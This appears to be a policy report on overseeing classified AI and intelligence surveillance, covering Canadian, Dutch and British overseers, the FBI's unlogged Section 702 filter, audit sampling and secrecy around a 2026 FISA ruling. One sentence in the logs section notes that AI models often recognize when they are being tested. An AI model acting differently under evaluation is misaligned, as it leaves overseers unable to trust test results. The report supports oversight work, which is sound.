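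### Advice and approval in Canada

NSIRA is the most similar of these bodies to the PCLOB, though it has much wider access. It cannot give orders. It can see all information that departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences (records of ministers' private deliberations). In 2024 it sent Parliament its first special report, on how agencies had shared intelligence about Chinese political interference, according to NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report*.

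Its recent reviews have found several possible or confirmed breaches of the law:

- The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications, broke a ban on directing its activities at Canadians when it analyzed information from an electronic device, as meadowlakeNOW's *Cyberspy agency breached law by directing actions at Canadian* (2026) reports.
- The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) listed 22 breaches of Canada's charter of rights in its director's report for 2023–24 but reported none of them to its minister as potentially unlawful conduct, according to Lethbridge News Now.
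- CSIS may also have broken the law in 2022 and 2023 when it used a power that lets some employees commit offenses while gathering information. Bronskill (2026), in *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority*, reported this finding in September 2026.

The second case shows the influence and limits of advice. NSIRA had complained for years about how CSIS interpreted its duty to report unlawful conduct, and in 2025 CSIS adopted a broader interpretation. NSIRA's criticism probably contributed, but CSIS could choose when to act on it. The third case shows how late a review can come, since the finding was released about three years or more after the operations.

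Canada also has an official who can reject certain intelligence activities. The intelligence commissioner, a retired judge who works part-time, must approve these activities after a minister or the director of CSIS has authorized them. According to his office's *Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026), he approved 13 authorizations in full and one in part in 2025. He rejected a new category of offenses that CSIS employees would have been allowed to commit. The minister had not explained how some of the acts would stay within the law's limits, or how they might affect institutions such as universities and the press.

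The commissioner's most useful power may be setting how long an approval lasts. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years. It had not supplied information about an incident in which it kept material on Canadians for too long, so the commissioner approved only one year. CSIS had answered his concerns by the time it applied for a renewal in 2025, and he approved the renewal. The one-year approval let CSIS keep the data, which a refusal would not have done, and gave it much more reason to respond quickly than a five-year approval would have.

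But the commissioner works mainly from the record that the agencies submit. On that basis he concluded in 2025 that CSE took its ban on targeting Canadians very seriously and that accidental targeting was extremely rare. NSIRA then published its finding that CSE had broken the ban. The commissioner would have struggled to discover that breach from an application, though one breach does not prove him wrong.

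In October 2025, NSIRA began reviewing how Canadian agencies define, use and govern AI in national security. Its announcement letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the work may include independent inspections of technical systems. NSIRA intends the review to provide a baseline for later ones. No findings appear to be public yet. CSIS plans to test AI for transcription and translation, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

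### Is advance approval too slow?

Intelligence agencies reasonably worry about delay, because a target may change phones or a hacker may switch servers while a committee is reading. The Dutch figures suggest that the committee itself need not take long. In 2025, the TIB decided about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval. TIB (2025) reported handling a then-record 4,445 requests in 2024 without a backlog. These figures exclude the time the services spend preparing requests, which may be a large part of the burden.

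In an emergency, an agency can usually act first and face review soon afterward. A Dutch minister can approve an operation orally, and the service must then send the TIB a written request without delay. If the TIB finds the approval unlawful, the service must immediately destroy everything it collected. Under a similar British procedure, a commissioner must rule within three working days.

Agencies may call ordinary cases urgent. In Britain, 19% of hacking warrants and 9% of interception warrants were urgent in 2024. The Dutch share fell from 5.7% of all requests in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025. The TIB and CTIVD jointly wrote to the services in 2024, urging them to submit emergency requests promptly, though the TIB does not say that this caused the fall. In four cases in 2025, the TIB found that a service should not have used the emergency route, but imposed no consequences. An overseer of AI should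 at least be able to shorten the next approval when an agency misuses the emergency route.

An overseer of a targeting or watchlisting system would approve rules instead of individual outputs, as the FISA court did under Section 702. It would therefore also need to check a sample of the outputs.

### Does approval make the overseer responsible?

The agencies also object that an overseer that approves a program becomes partly responsible for it. If the program later fails, the agency can point to the approval, and the overseer has a reason to defend its decision. The TIB's effort to keep a long-running operation going suggests this concern is realistic.

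One option is to have different bodies approve and inspect, as Canada and the Netherlands do. Canada's NSIRA does not approve the powers CSIS uses, so it can criticize how CSIS used them without having to defend its own decision. But separation can leave each body with only part of the evidence, which is one reason the Dutch overseers want to merge. Britain's IPCO does both jobs, and its 2024 report describes work on a system that will let its judges flag warrants for inspectors to examine. Germany's arrangement seems the best compromise, because different people do the two jobs and an inspector's finding can go directly to someone who can make a binding decision.

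An overseer without the power of advance approval would still bear responsibility, because an inspector who knows about a dangerous system and says nothing shares some of the blame for what follows. But a body with a veto has to decide before anyone is harmed and put its reasons on record.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

An AI system can change after approval even if its name and purpose stay the same. A contractor may replace the underlying model, or analysts may lower the score at which a watchlisting tool flags a person. Lowering the score requires no retraining, but it could cause the tool to flag many more innocent people. A single initial approval would therefore soon cover a system that the overseer had never examined.

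The simplest protection is an approval that expires. Dutch approvals generally last three months, and ordinary British interception warrants last six months. For AI used in criminal justice, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) recommends yearly reassessment of systems that pose a substantial risk. A year seems a reasonable maximum for classified systems too, with shorter periods for new or poorly tested ones.

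Renewal should depend on evidence of how the program has worked in practice. The TIB can reject a request if the service leaves out what the same method produced within the past year. It has also questioned whether the useful results of tapping internet cables justify the amount of data collected. In Canada, the intelligence commissioner noted that CSIS had rarely searched one dataset, which weakened the agency's case for keeping the data. For a watchlisting model, the agency could report how many people the model flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and how often staff overruled it.

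Expiry is not enough if the system changes the week after a renewal. The Council on Criminal Justice would require a full new assessment when an update alters a system's core functions, learning process or decision logic, or when someone applies it to a new use or population. For a classified system, these changes should require new approval:

- a different underlying model, or retraining on a new type of data
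- a new purpose, region or group of people
- a threshold outside the range that the overseer approved
- less human checking before officials act on a result

Requiring approval for every security patch would be wasteful and might leave known flaws in place. The overseer could approve a range of routine updates in advance, as long as the agency records each one and repeats a fixed set of tests. In a loosely similar case, Canada's commissioner let a minister's approval cover offenses that were not yet in force, because they were clearly defined and likely to take effect. An urgent change outside the approved range could go ahead under an emergency rule like the one for Dutch operations, with prompt review afterward.

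The agency should not decide alone whether a change is important. Giving the overseer access to a log of all changes would let inspectors find major ones that the agency had classified as minor. The approval also has to specify exactly what it covers. The Dutch defense minister won the appeal against the TIB because the two had understood the scope of an operation differently, and the same could easily happen with a model that has several versions and settings. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, suggests useful questions, including who decides how often to retrain and test a model and who may change its settings. The panel's advice is not official IPCO policy.

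Suspension is for problems that cannot wait for a renewal. It should be available after a serious incident, or when error rates exceed a limit set in the approval. It also needs to be narrow enough that an overseer will use it. The TIB was reluctant to interrupt a single intelligence operation, and switching off an entire military command system during a war would be far harder. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel asks whether an agency can halt a model at different stages, which would allow a partial suspension. After a strike like the one in Minab, an overseer could suspend the use of target files with unresolved warnings about old intelligence, while leaving the rest of Maven running. The agency could appeal, but the suspension should stay in force during the appeal unless a judge lifts it.

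Orders to delete data also need to cover models trained on that data. If an agency trains a model on messages it collected illegally, deleting only the messages leaves the agency with much of what it learned from them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' photos, as well as photos it had kept improperly. An overseer of classified AI would need the same power, and agencies would need to record which data went into each model so they could comply.

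## What access and staff does it take to check a classified AI system?

An overseer with the power to stop a program can still miss its problems if staff see only the records that the agency's software keeps. For about ten years, a feature in the FBI's main system for Section 702 data let agents search messages without leaving a record of the search. Starting in April 2024, Justice Department lawyers had to review every search for an American that the FBI recorded, but that review could not have found searches made with this feature.

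### The FBI's filter tool

The feature, called the participants filter, dates from 2014. An agent would run an ordinary query, for example on a foreign target's email address. The agent could then pick an FBI case file or an account from a drop-down menu or search bar, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The filter listed the people who had been in contact with the target, and the agent could select one and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had.

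Some of the people on those lists were probably Americans. To query an American's name or account, FBI staff must now give a written reason, get approval in advance and leave a record. The filter did not prompt agents for a reason or an approval, and the system did not record its use.

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed the filter in August 2024, while reviewing an FBI field office. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, these lawyers cannot access the FBI's system themselves and usually work from logs that the FBI sends them each week. On visits, they sometimes watch agents use the system, and they had found other problem features this way. They promptly told the FISA court about the filter, and the court ordered further reports. In February 2025, the lawyers concluded that selecting a participant ran a new search, using that person's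 account as the search term.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion*, dated March 18, 2025, covers the filter in two paragraphs. The judge noted that the Justice Department had no historical data to show whether past uses had followed the rules, and that the FBI had switched the filter off, but still approved the government's procedures. When ODNI published the opinion that September, its announcement mentioned the FBI's improving compliance but not the filter.

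The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that the system records each use as a query and prompts the agent with the usual questions. The Justice Department accepted the new version, and the FBI switched it back on later in 2025.

PCLOB staff judged that the past risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the agent's first query had already returned. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the same episode "evasion" of the 2024 law. It argues that the true number of FBI searches for Americans in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that the reported improvement in compliance is unreliable because nobody audited these searches.

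The PCLOB staff are right that the filter rarely gave agents anything new to read, but the rules on searching for Americans are meant to control whom an agent looks for in a large collection of messages. An agent could have queried a foreign target, which requires no lawyer's approval, and then picked out an American from the list. No public evidence shows that anyone did this to avoid the rules, and the filter is older than most of the rules it broke, so "evasion" seems too strong. The Brennan Center is right about the numbers, because the official 2024 total covers only the searches the system recorded.

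Similar tools may have remained in use. The Brennan Center, citing the New York Times and the Washington Post, reports that the FISA court found in a March 2026 opinion that another FBI filter skipped the required steps, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, complains that the government kept no audit trail of these searches. EPIC has sued for the opinion's release.

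An AI system could easily have the same gap, because it may open, rank or summarize messages without anyone typing a search. Inspectors therefore have to examine the software and watch people use it, as well as read the records.

### Finding the system and its purpose

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to screen one million intercepted messages a day for signs of a planned attack, and its analysts read only the messages the model flags.

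Inspectors would start with the agency's inventory of AI systems, but they could not assume it was complete. The FBI did not think of its filter as a search tool, so a list of search tools would have left it out. Inspectors can compare the inventory with purchasing records, computing bills and the software installed on the network. They should also ask analysts which tools they use, since an AI feature may have arrived in a routine update to an ordinary program.

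Inspectors also need to examine the system's purpose and legal basis. Miranda Bogen, who heads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told a PCLOB forum that a system's technical performance is irrelevant if its purpose is improper, such as mass surveillance without legal authority (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024). Inspectors need the agency's legal analysis so they can compare it with what the software does.

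A dispute over an NSA system shows why. The system automatically searched Section 702 data for phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that the NSA was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333, the general order on intelligence activities. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so some of the searches might not have met FISA's standard. The government said internal policies kept the NSA's choices of what to monitor within the narrower definition. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this claim and demanded more.

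The government had also told the court that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. Analysts come to depend on a useful tool, which makes it much harder to switch off. If the screening model drew on another program's watchlist, the best time to check whether it could lawfully do so would be before analysts started using the model.

### Training data and live data

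Inspectors would ask where the messages in the training data came from, whether the agency collected them lawfully, and who labeled them important or harmless. A model trained on analysts' past decisions tends to repeat their habits. Bogen describes a possible system that would nominate new Section 702 targets by comparing people with the hundreds of thousands agencies have targeted before. The legal standard for choosing a target is low, so the law would do little to restrain such a system.

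Inspectors can test the labels by giving a sample of training messages to two experienced analysts, without showing them the original labels. If the analysts often disagree about which messages are suspicious, the model has learned from unreliable labels, and its measured accuracy means little.

The messages the model screens today may also differ from the ones it learned from. The FBI had a similar problem with a much simpler tool, an automatic alert that marked empty messages. When some chat services changed their formats, the alert began to mark messages that had content, and those marks could keep the messages in the system past their deletion date. The FBI cannot tell how many it kept, because its records do not show which marks came from automatic alerts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered the likely harm small.

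New slang or a format change in a popular messaging app could affect the screening model in the same way. Inspectors should compare recent messages with the training set and check that the records separate the software's actions from the staff's.

### Testing on real cases

Suppose that 50 of the day's million messages really matter. The model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

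| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,950 | about 998,955 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4% of the model's flags are right. The model rarely flags any given harmless message, but there are so many harmless messages that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones. The agency could still truthfully describe the model as 99.9% accurate, though a model that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.995%. Inspectors should instead ask what share of the flags are right and what share of the important messages the model catches.

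Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what happens after the model flags a message. If an analyst reads the message, the agency finds 45 important messages by reading about 1,045 instead of a million. At five minutes each, this takes about 87 hours a day, or full-time work for eleven analysts. If a flag puts the sender on a watchlist, the model makes about 1,000 mistakes a day, each of which could harm someone.

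The five missed messages are much harder to find. Inspectors would have to read roughly 600,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages, drawn from many days, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A more practical method is to collect messages from past cases with known outcomes and insert them into the daily stream. If the model caught 180 out of 200, its true rate for messages of that kind would probably be between 85% and 94%. This method is likely to overstate the model's accuracy, since the agency only knows about cases that someone caught. Inspectors should check the results separately for each language and region, because a good average can hide a group of people whose messages the model often misreads.

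Inspectors also need to test the analysts. Bogen recommends asking how far staff defer to an AI system's recommendations. Inspectors could plant some harmless messages among those the system flags and count how often analysts accept them as threats. If five people take over the work of eleven analysts, they will probably accept more of them.

Inspectors should also find out who sets the score at which the model flags a message. Suppose a manager lowers it, so that the model catches 47 of the 50 important messages but wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. The agency then catches two more important messages a day but also gets about 1,000 more false flags. The manager may have good reasons, but the agency should record who made the change and why.

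Recent AI models often recognize when someone is testing them, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

### Logs and audit samples

For each flagged message, the log should show the model version, the score, the threshold, who opened the message and what they did next. At about 1,045 flags a day, the model would produce around 380,000 records a year. Few overseers could read them all, so most would have to check a sample.

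If a share *p* of the records contains a violation, a randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* records are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the inspectors need that figure to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, inspectors need a random sample of 299 records if 1% of records contain violations, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. The sample size depends mainly on how rare violations are and hardly at all on the total number of records, as long as the sample is a small part of that total.

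If inspectors find no violations in a sample of 299 records, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the records contain violations. That could still mean almost 3,800 violations a year. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every violation. If they overlook half of them, they need a sample of 598 records.

Violations can also be concentrated in one place. In reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, mostly covering 2024, the Justice Department found that 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) failed the legal standard. One division accounted for 46 of those failures in only 396 searches, a rate of 11.6%. A random sample of 299 searches across all 17 divisions would include about six from that division and could easily miss the problem. Inspectors should therefore sample each office and each model version separately.

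Wrong labels can also remove records from the audit. In December 2024, the government told the court in a quarterly report that the FBI had run 2,275 searches for Americans. It also reported 56 searches that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. An audit of only the searches labeled as involving an American would have missed those 56.

An auditor cannot find activity that the system does not log by reading its records, whether they read 299 of them or all of them. This is why the Justice Department could review every recorded search for an American without finding the ones made through the filter.

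Inspectors can look for unlogged activity in other ways:

- Use every function in the software themselves, then check whether each use appears in the log.
- Compare the number of messages the database delivered with the number that the logged searches explain.
- Watch analysts work for a day.
- Have an engineer read the code for each function that retrieves messages.

The first of these checks is cheap and would probably have exposed the FBI's filter in an afternoon.

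Detailed logs can themselves contain sensitive material. Agencies monitor what their employees do on classified computers, and the FBI thinks its monitoring records probably contain some raw Section 702 material. The court found that the FBI had not been meeting the training requirements for people with access to those records. An overseer that demands fuller logs should also limit who can read them and how long the agency keeps them.

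### Versions, contractors and incidents

A test result applies only to the version that the inspectors tested. They can confirm that the agency is running the approved model by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the model's files that change if the files are altered. They should also record the agency's settings and instructions, since these can change the results even when the files stay the same.

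After an update, the agency should repeat its tests, including tests of functions that nobody meant to change. In November 2020, a coding error in an FBI software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept about 72 million items from various kinds of FISA surveillance past their deletion dates. Staff opened 130,514 of them after those dates, and the FBI shared information from the overdue items 193 times. A weekly search for anything past its deletion date would have revealed the error quickly.

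Contractors may be able to change a system without the agency noticing, so inspectors need a list of everyone outside the agency who can read the messages, update the model or see the logs. The agency's contract should also let inspectors examine the vendor's training records and test results, and interview its engineers. Otherwise the vendor may refuse, claiming trade secrets.

Finally, the inspectors would review incidents, including complaints, outages and cases where analysts overruled the model. A low number may mean that the system works well or that people have stopped reporting. Reports may also arrive late, as happened after the NSA began moving its compliance reports to a new system in August 2024. In the three months before September, it was late with 63 notices about targets who turned out to be Americans or possibly inside the United States. In the next three months, it was late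 with 889, by an average of about 11 business days. The government said the change had delayed the reports without causing more surveillance errors, but an overseer who relied on those notices would have been weeks behind.

### Who could do this work?

A first inspection of the screening model would need at least an engineer, a statistician, a lawyer and someone who has worked as an intelligence analyst. If each inspection took three months, the team could cover four systems a year. Few existing overseers could form even one such team from their own staff.

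| Body | Size | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|
| PCLOB, end of 2023 | 25 employees | One technologist |
| FBI's internal audit team for national security, 2025 | Six or seven people, half of them contractors for part of the year | Auditing, finance and information technology |
| Dutch TIB, end of 2025 | 17 staff | One of its three members is a technical expert |
| Pentagon's inspector general | More than 1,000 employees | Mainly auditors and investigators |
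| British commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel | A small group of part-time advisers | Science and engineering |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Testing advanced AI models |

Even when the PCLOB had a quorum, Bogen doubted it could "look under the hood" of AI systems itself. She thought it should make sure the agencies had done so, and then examine the results. This is realistic for a board with one technologist, but it would not have uncovered the FBI's filter, because the FBI did not know there was anything to check. A better plan is to review the agencies' own tests for most systems and thoroughly inspect a few, without telling the agencies in advance which ones.

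Inspectors general have far more people, and their auditors can learn to do much of the work on inventories, logs and incidents, but they would need specialists for the tests. The British panel has the right expertise, but its part-time advisers cannot spend months on one system.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, comes closest to having enough testers. But it studies what models can do and how they might go wrong, not whether an intelligence agency is using one lawfully. The same is true of its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An overseer could borrow testers from such an institute but still choose which systems to test, decide the legal questions and write the final report itself.

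Overseers could also use their existing staff more efficiently. The FBI's audit team and the Justice Department's lawyers both review every recorded search for an American. The department's Office of the Inspector General found that the two reviews largely duplicated each other and suggested that the FBI team use samples or examine things the lawyers do not. At the time, the FBI team had three employees, three contract auditors and more than a dozen vacancies.

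### Pay, clearances and secondments

The law caps PCLOB staff pay at a fixed federal rate, about $183,000 in 2025. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The AI Security Institute has advertised up to £145,000 for senior researchers, about half of it an allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. An American overseer could use a similar allowance, but the companies would still usually outbid it. It would do better to offer one- or two-year posts to people who want to see how governments use these systems, and to train some of its permanent staff.

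New staff also need security clearances, which can take many months, and the executive branch decides who gets one. The FBI's audit team had sent several candidates for background checks when the new administration froze civilian hiring on January 20, 2025, and the posts stayed empty. Congress could exempt an overseer from hiring freezes, set a deadline for decisions on its staff's clearances, and require written reasons for any refusal. The overseer could also keep a pool of outside engineers who already have clearances, much as the FISA court does with amici.

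Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another body, would help with both problems. Government laboratories and testing institutes already employ engineers with clearances. People from the inspected agency would know the systems best, but they might hesitate to criticize colleagues they will soon rejoin. They should not inspect their former unit, and their agency should have no say in their performance reviews during the secondment. An overseer should not let a vendor's employees inspect the model it sells, even if they know it better than anyone else.

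### Depending on the agency or its vendor

The Justice Department's lawyers depended on FBI logs to know what to review. An overseer should have its own read-only accounts, so its staff can look at the system without asking an FBI employee to operate it or waiting for a weekly file.

The FBI's system would make some of this difficult. Employees called it "antiquated" and "brittle", and the FBI could not add a practice area where people could try features without searching real data. In May 2025 ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to add near-real-time compliance monitoring within a year. Requiring logging, inspection accounts and a test area in the contract for a new system is probably much cheaper than adding them to an old one.

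An overseer could go further and run its own copy of the model on its own classified computers. This would prevent the agency or vendor from adjusting the system for the test. But a second copy of the model and its data gives foreign spies a second target, and a small overseer may not protect it well. For most systems, it seems better for the overseer to use its own accounts on the agency's computers and send test messages that neither the agency nor the vendor has seen. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the overseer also needs logs from those servers.

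Contractors can also become part of the oversight. A private company built the dashboards that the FBI uses to monitor searches, and supplied half of the audit team under an agreement due to end in 2026. It also helped develop a tool that scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. One FBI witness worried that the scores might be inaccurate and that staff would rely on them too much.

An overseer of the screening model would probably want its own AI to search the logs for unusual patterns, and it would have to test that AI as carefully as it tests the agency's. It should also choose a model from a different company, because two versions of the same model are more likely to miss the same things.

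## What can an overseer of secret systems make public?

In the United States, even an overseer with good access and good engineers usually needs the executive branch's permission to tell the public that a secret system breaks the rules. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court renewed Section 702 surveillance for a year, in a ruling that reportedly found serious problems with how three agencies search the data. Congress spent the spring arguing over Section 702 and let it lapse in June. The ruling was still secret in early December, and the legal deadline for publishing it had almost certainly passed.

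### Who controls each release

In 2013, senators wrote to the FISA court asking for public summaries of its important rulings. The court wrote back that this would be difficult, which left the job to the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FAS's *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions*. The letters themselves stayed secret until the New York Times obtained them.

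The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the director of national intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, to conduct a declassification review of every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and to publish as much of each opinion as practicable. Congress later added a deadline of 180 days from the start of the review.

The U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* section lets the director waive publication of a particular opinion. It then requires the attorney general to write a public summary of the legal interpretation, labeled as not part of the court's opinion.

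Other releases follow different rules, but the executive branch controls nearly all of them.

| Release | Who publishes it | Who decides what stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Significant FISA court opinions | ODNI | The director of national intelligence, after consulting the attorney general |
| Yearly counts of the court's rulings | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts | The executive branch, which can classify individual numbers |
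| Yearly counts of targets and searches | ODNI | ODNI and the agencies |
| Reports by inspectors general and the PCLOB | The overseer | The agencies whose secrets are in the report |
| Classified notices and reports to Congress | Usually nobody | The executive branch, unless Congress votes to release them |

Inspectors general and the PCLOB often write two versions of a report, one classified and one public. This can work well when the agencies cooperate, as they did during the PCLOB's first investigations. But an agency that dislikes a finding can delay the public version or black out the evidence behind it.

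Notifying Congress informs people who can change the law. In April, the Justice Department gave Congress the March 2026 ruling, which was still classified. Legislators who read it could vote with it in mind but could not explain their votes to the public.

In *FISA* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans' privacy. The director of national intelligence had refused to make the interpretation public, so Wyden put a classified explanation in a secure room and urged other senators to read it. Voters learned from him only that the interpretation exists and affects their privacy.

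The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the First Amendment requires the FISA court to publish its legal opinions with only the necessary redactions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021 (ACLU, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*).

### The ruling of March 17, 2026

Most of what the public knows about the ruling comes from press reports and from Wyden, who said that the court "found major compliance problems" directly related to Americans' constitutional rights. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The ruling reportedly covers a different FBI filter from the one found in 2024, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA.

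The Brennan Center points out that, if those reports are right, the official numbers of searches for Americans in 2025 are too low for all three agencies. ODNI published its yearly statistics on April 1, two weeks after the ruling, but the public did not receive the court's reasons for doubting the numbers.

The court gave the administration until April 16 to appeal or fix the problems, according to Demand Progress. Wyden told the Senate that day that the press was reporting an appeal, but the outcome is not public.

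In an April 13 letter to colleagues, Wyden had asked for the ruling's release before Congress debated Section 702 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). At the end of April, the Senate took up a 45-day extension of the program. Wyden tried to attach a requirement to declassify the ruling, but Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the intelligence committee, objected, according to The American Prospect (2026).

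Wyden settled for a letter from Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's top Democrat. They told the director of national intelligence and the acting attorney general that they expected the review to end and the ruling to be public within 15 days. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* includes the letter's full text. The letter was only a request, and May 15 passed without a release. Wyden complained in his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that the executive branch had "ignored" the committee's leaders.

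In early June, Wyden left a classified letter describing the court's findings for other senators to read. Supporters of Section 702 argued that the 2024 reforms had fixed the problems, and Wyden replied that they had not. The court's ruling would have been the best available evidence on that dispute, but the public could not see it and legislators could not quote it.

The ruling still matters because, as EPIC notes, the surveillance that continues after the lapse depends on it. In November, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, another Democrat, were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress takes office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Congress may therefore vote on the program again before the ruling is public.

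### Is the government breaking the law?

It probably is, although when that began is debatable. EPIC counts 180 days from the ruling to reach a deadline of September 13. But the 180 days run from the start of the review, and the statute sets no deadline for starting it.

The government's own practice in 2025 supports EPIC's count. ODNI released three important opinions that year, all within 180 days of the ruling itself.

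| Ruling | Subject | Released | Days after ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2025 | Refusal of an FBI surveillance technique | July 11, 2025 | 164 |
| February 20, 2025 | Refusal of the first plan for drug-trade surveillance | August 19, 2025 | 180 |
| March 18, 2025 | Yearly renewal of Section 702, with the FBI's filter problem | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| March 17, 2026 | Yearly renewal of Section 702, with more filter problems | Not by December 5, 2026 | 263 so far |

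Two of the releases came so close to 180 days after the ruling that officials were probably counting from that date. All three opinions also contained something unwelcome to the government, and the same administration published them all.

Even a literal reading puts the deadline in October. Cotton and Warner wrote, in a letter sent no later than May 1, that the review was already under way. If they were right, the 180 days ended by October 28. According to Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published the next day, the administration's critics had a strong case that it was breaking the law.

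No detailed public defense of the delay has appeared. The government could argue that the duty does not apply because the ruling contains no significant legal interpretation, but that seems unlikely to succeed if the judge had to decide whether using a filter counts as a search under the 2024 law. The director could also have used the waiver, but there is no sign of the public summary it requires. The statute makes no exception for a pending appeal. The office changed directors over the summer, which may have slowed the review but does not excuse the delay.

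The statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline. EPIC therefore used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue for them. It asked for the ruling on October 7, and ODNI agreed within about a week to handle the request quickly. EPIC sued on November 24 after ODNI did not answer two requests for an update, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

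The lawsuit could force ODNI to respond, but agencies may still withhold properly classified information under the act. *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) describes a similar case this spring, brought by the Cato Institute, the think tank where Eddington works. A judge gave the FBI until April 10 to process 28 pages about Section 702 violations. Markings on the pages suggest that the FBI finished its review on March 23. It sent 14 heavily redacted pages on April 13, two days before a scheduled vote on Section 702, and withheld the other 14.

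### A secret review of commercial AI models

The government has applied similar secrecy to its tests of commercial AI. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the NSA to design a review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems (Executive Order 14409). Companies would voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release.

The testing benchmarks are classified, and the White House has said it will keep the whole framework secret, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). About 100 organizations have approved early access to models, but the government has not published how it chose them. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November, the technology news site The Information reported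 in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still refusing to release information about the process.

The effects of a restriction can be hard to hide even when the reasons for it are secret. An export control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days in the summer, and customers noticed immediately. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. Outsiders could see both restrictions but had no published standard for judging them.

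De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published limits on features such as encryption strength or processor speed, so companies knew which products needed review, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

One possible threshold is the amount of computing used to train a model. Companies can calculate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A company could stay just below the limit, more efficient methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing, and later training could add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use this threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

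The proposal to publish the threshold for review is sensible because telling people that a review covers models that can break into computers unaided does not reveal which break-ins the testers will try. A public threshold could encourage companies to design around it, but they can also design around a secret one once they learn from experience which models the government reviews.

De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt public notice of any restriction and its basis. A developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. These measures would also work for an agency's own classified AI. For example, the agency could publish the minimum accuracy a watchlisting model must reach before use without revealing the languages or regions in which the model makes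 the most mistakes.

### What does secrecy protect?

The best argument against disclosure is that it helps adversaries change their behavior. In April 2026, a federal judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies. The judge accepted that releasing them would reveal "sensitive collection capabilities and targets of foreign intelligence", according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

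A harmless-looking detail can also become revealing when combined with others. Wyden quoted an AI company's chief executive who warned that AI can assemble scattered records about people into a detailed picture of their lives. A foreign intelligence service could do the same with scattered disclosures about an agency, so overseers have good reason to consider a new release together with everything already public.

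The government has published a great deal about its surveillance without any public report of harm. ODNI has released annual surveillance statistics 13 times, including estimates of the number of Section 702 targets. Its 2025 releases explained why the court had refused a surveillance technique and how an FBI tool had avoided the rules on searches. In each case, officials who knew the secret details judged that the rest was safe to publish.

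The lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that these releases were safe. Targets who switch apps don't announce it, and an agency may classify the loss. Still, Section 702 information appeared in a larger share of the president's daily intelligence articles in 2025 than in 2024, so the disclosures did not noticeably reduce the program's overall value.

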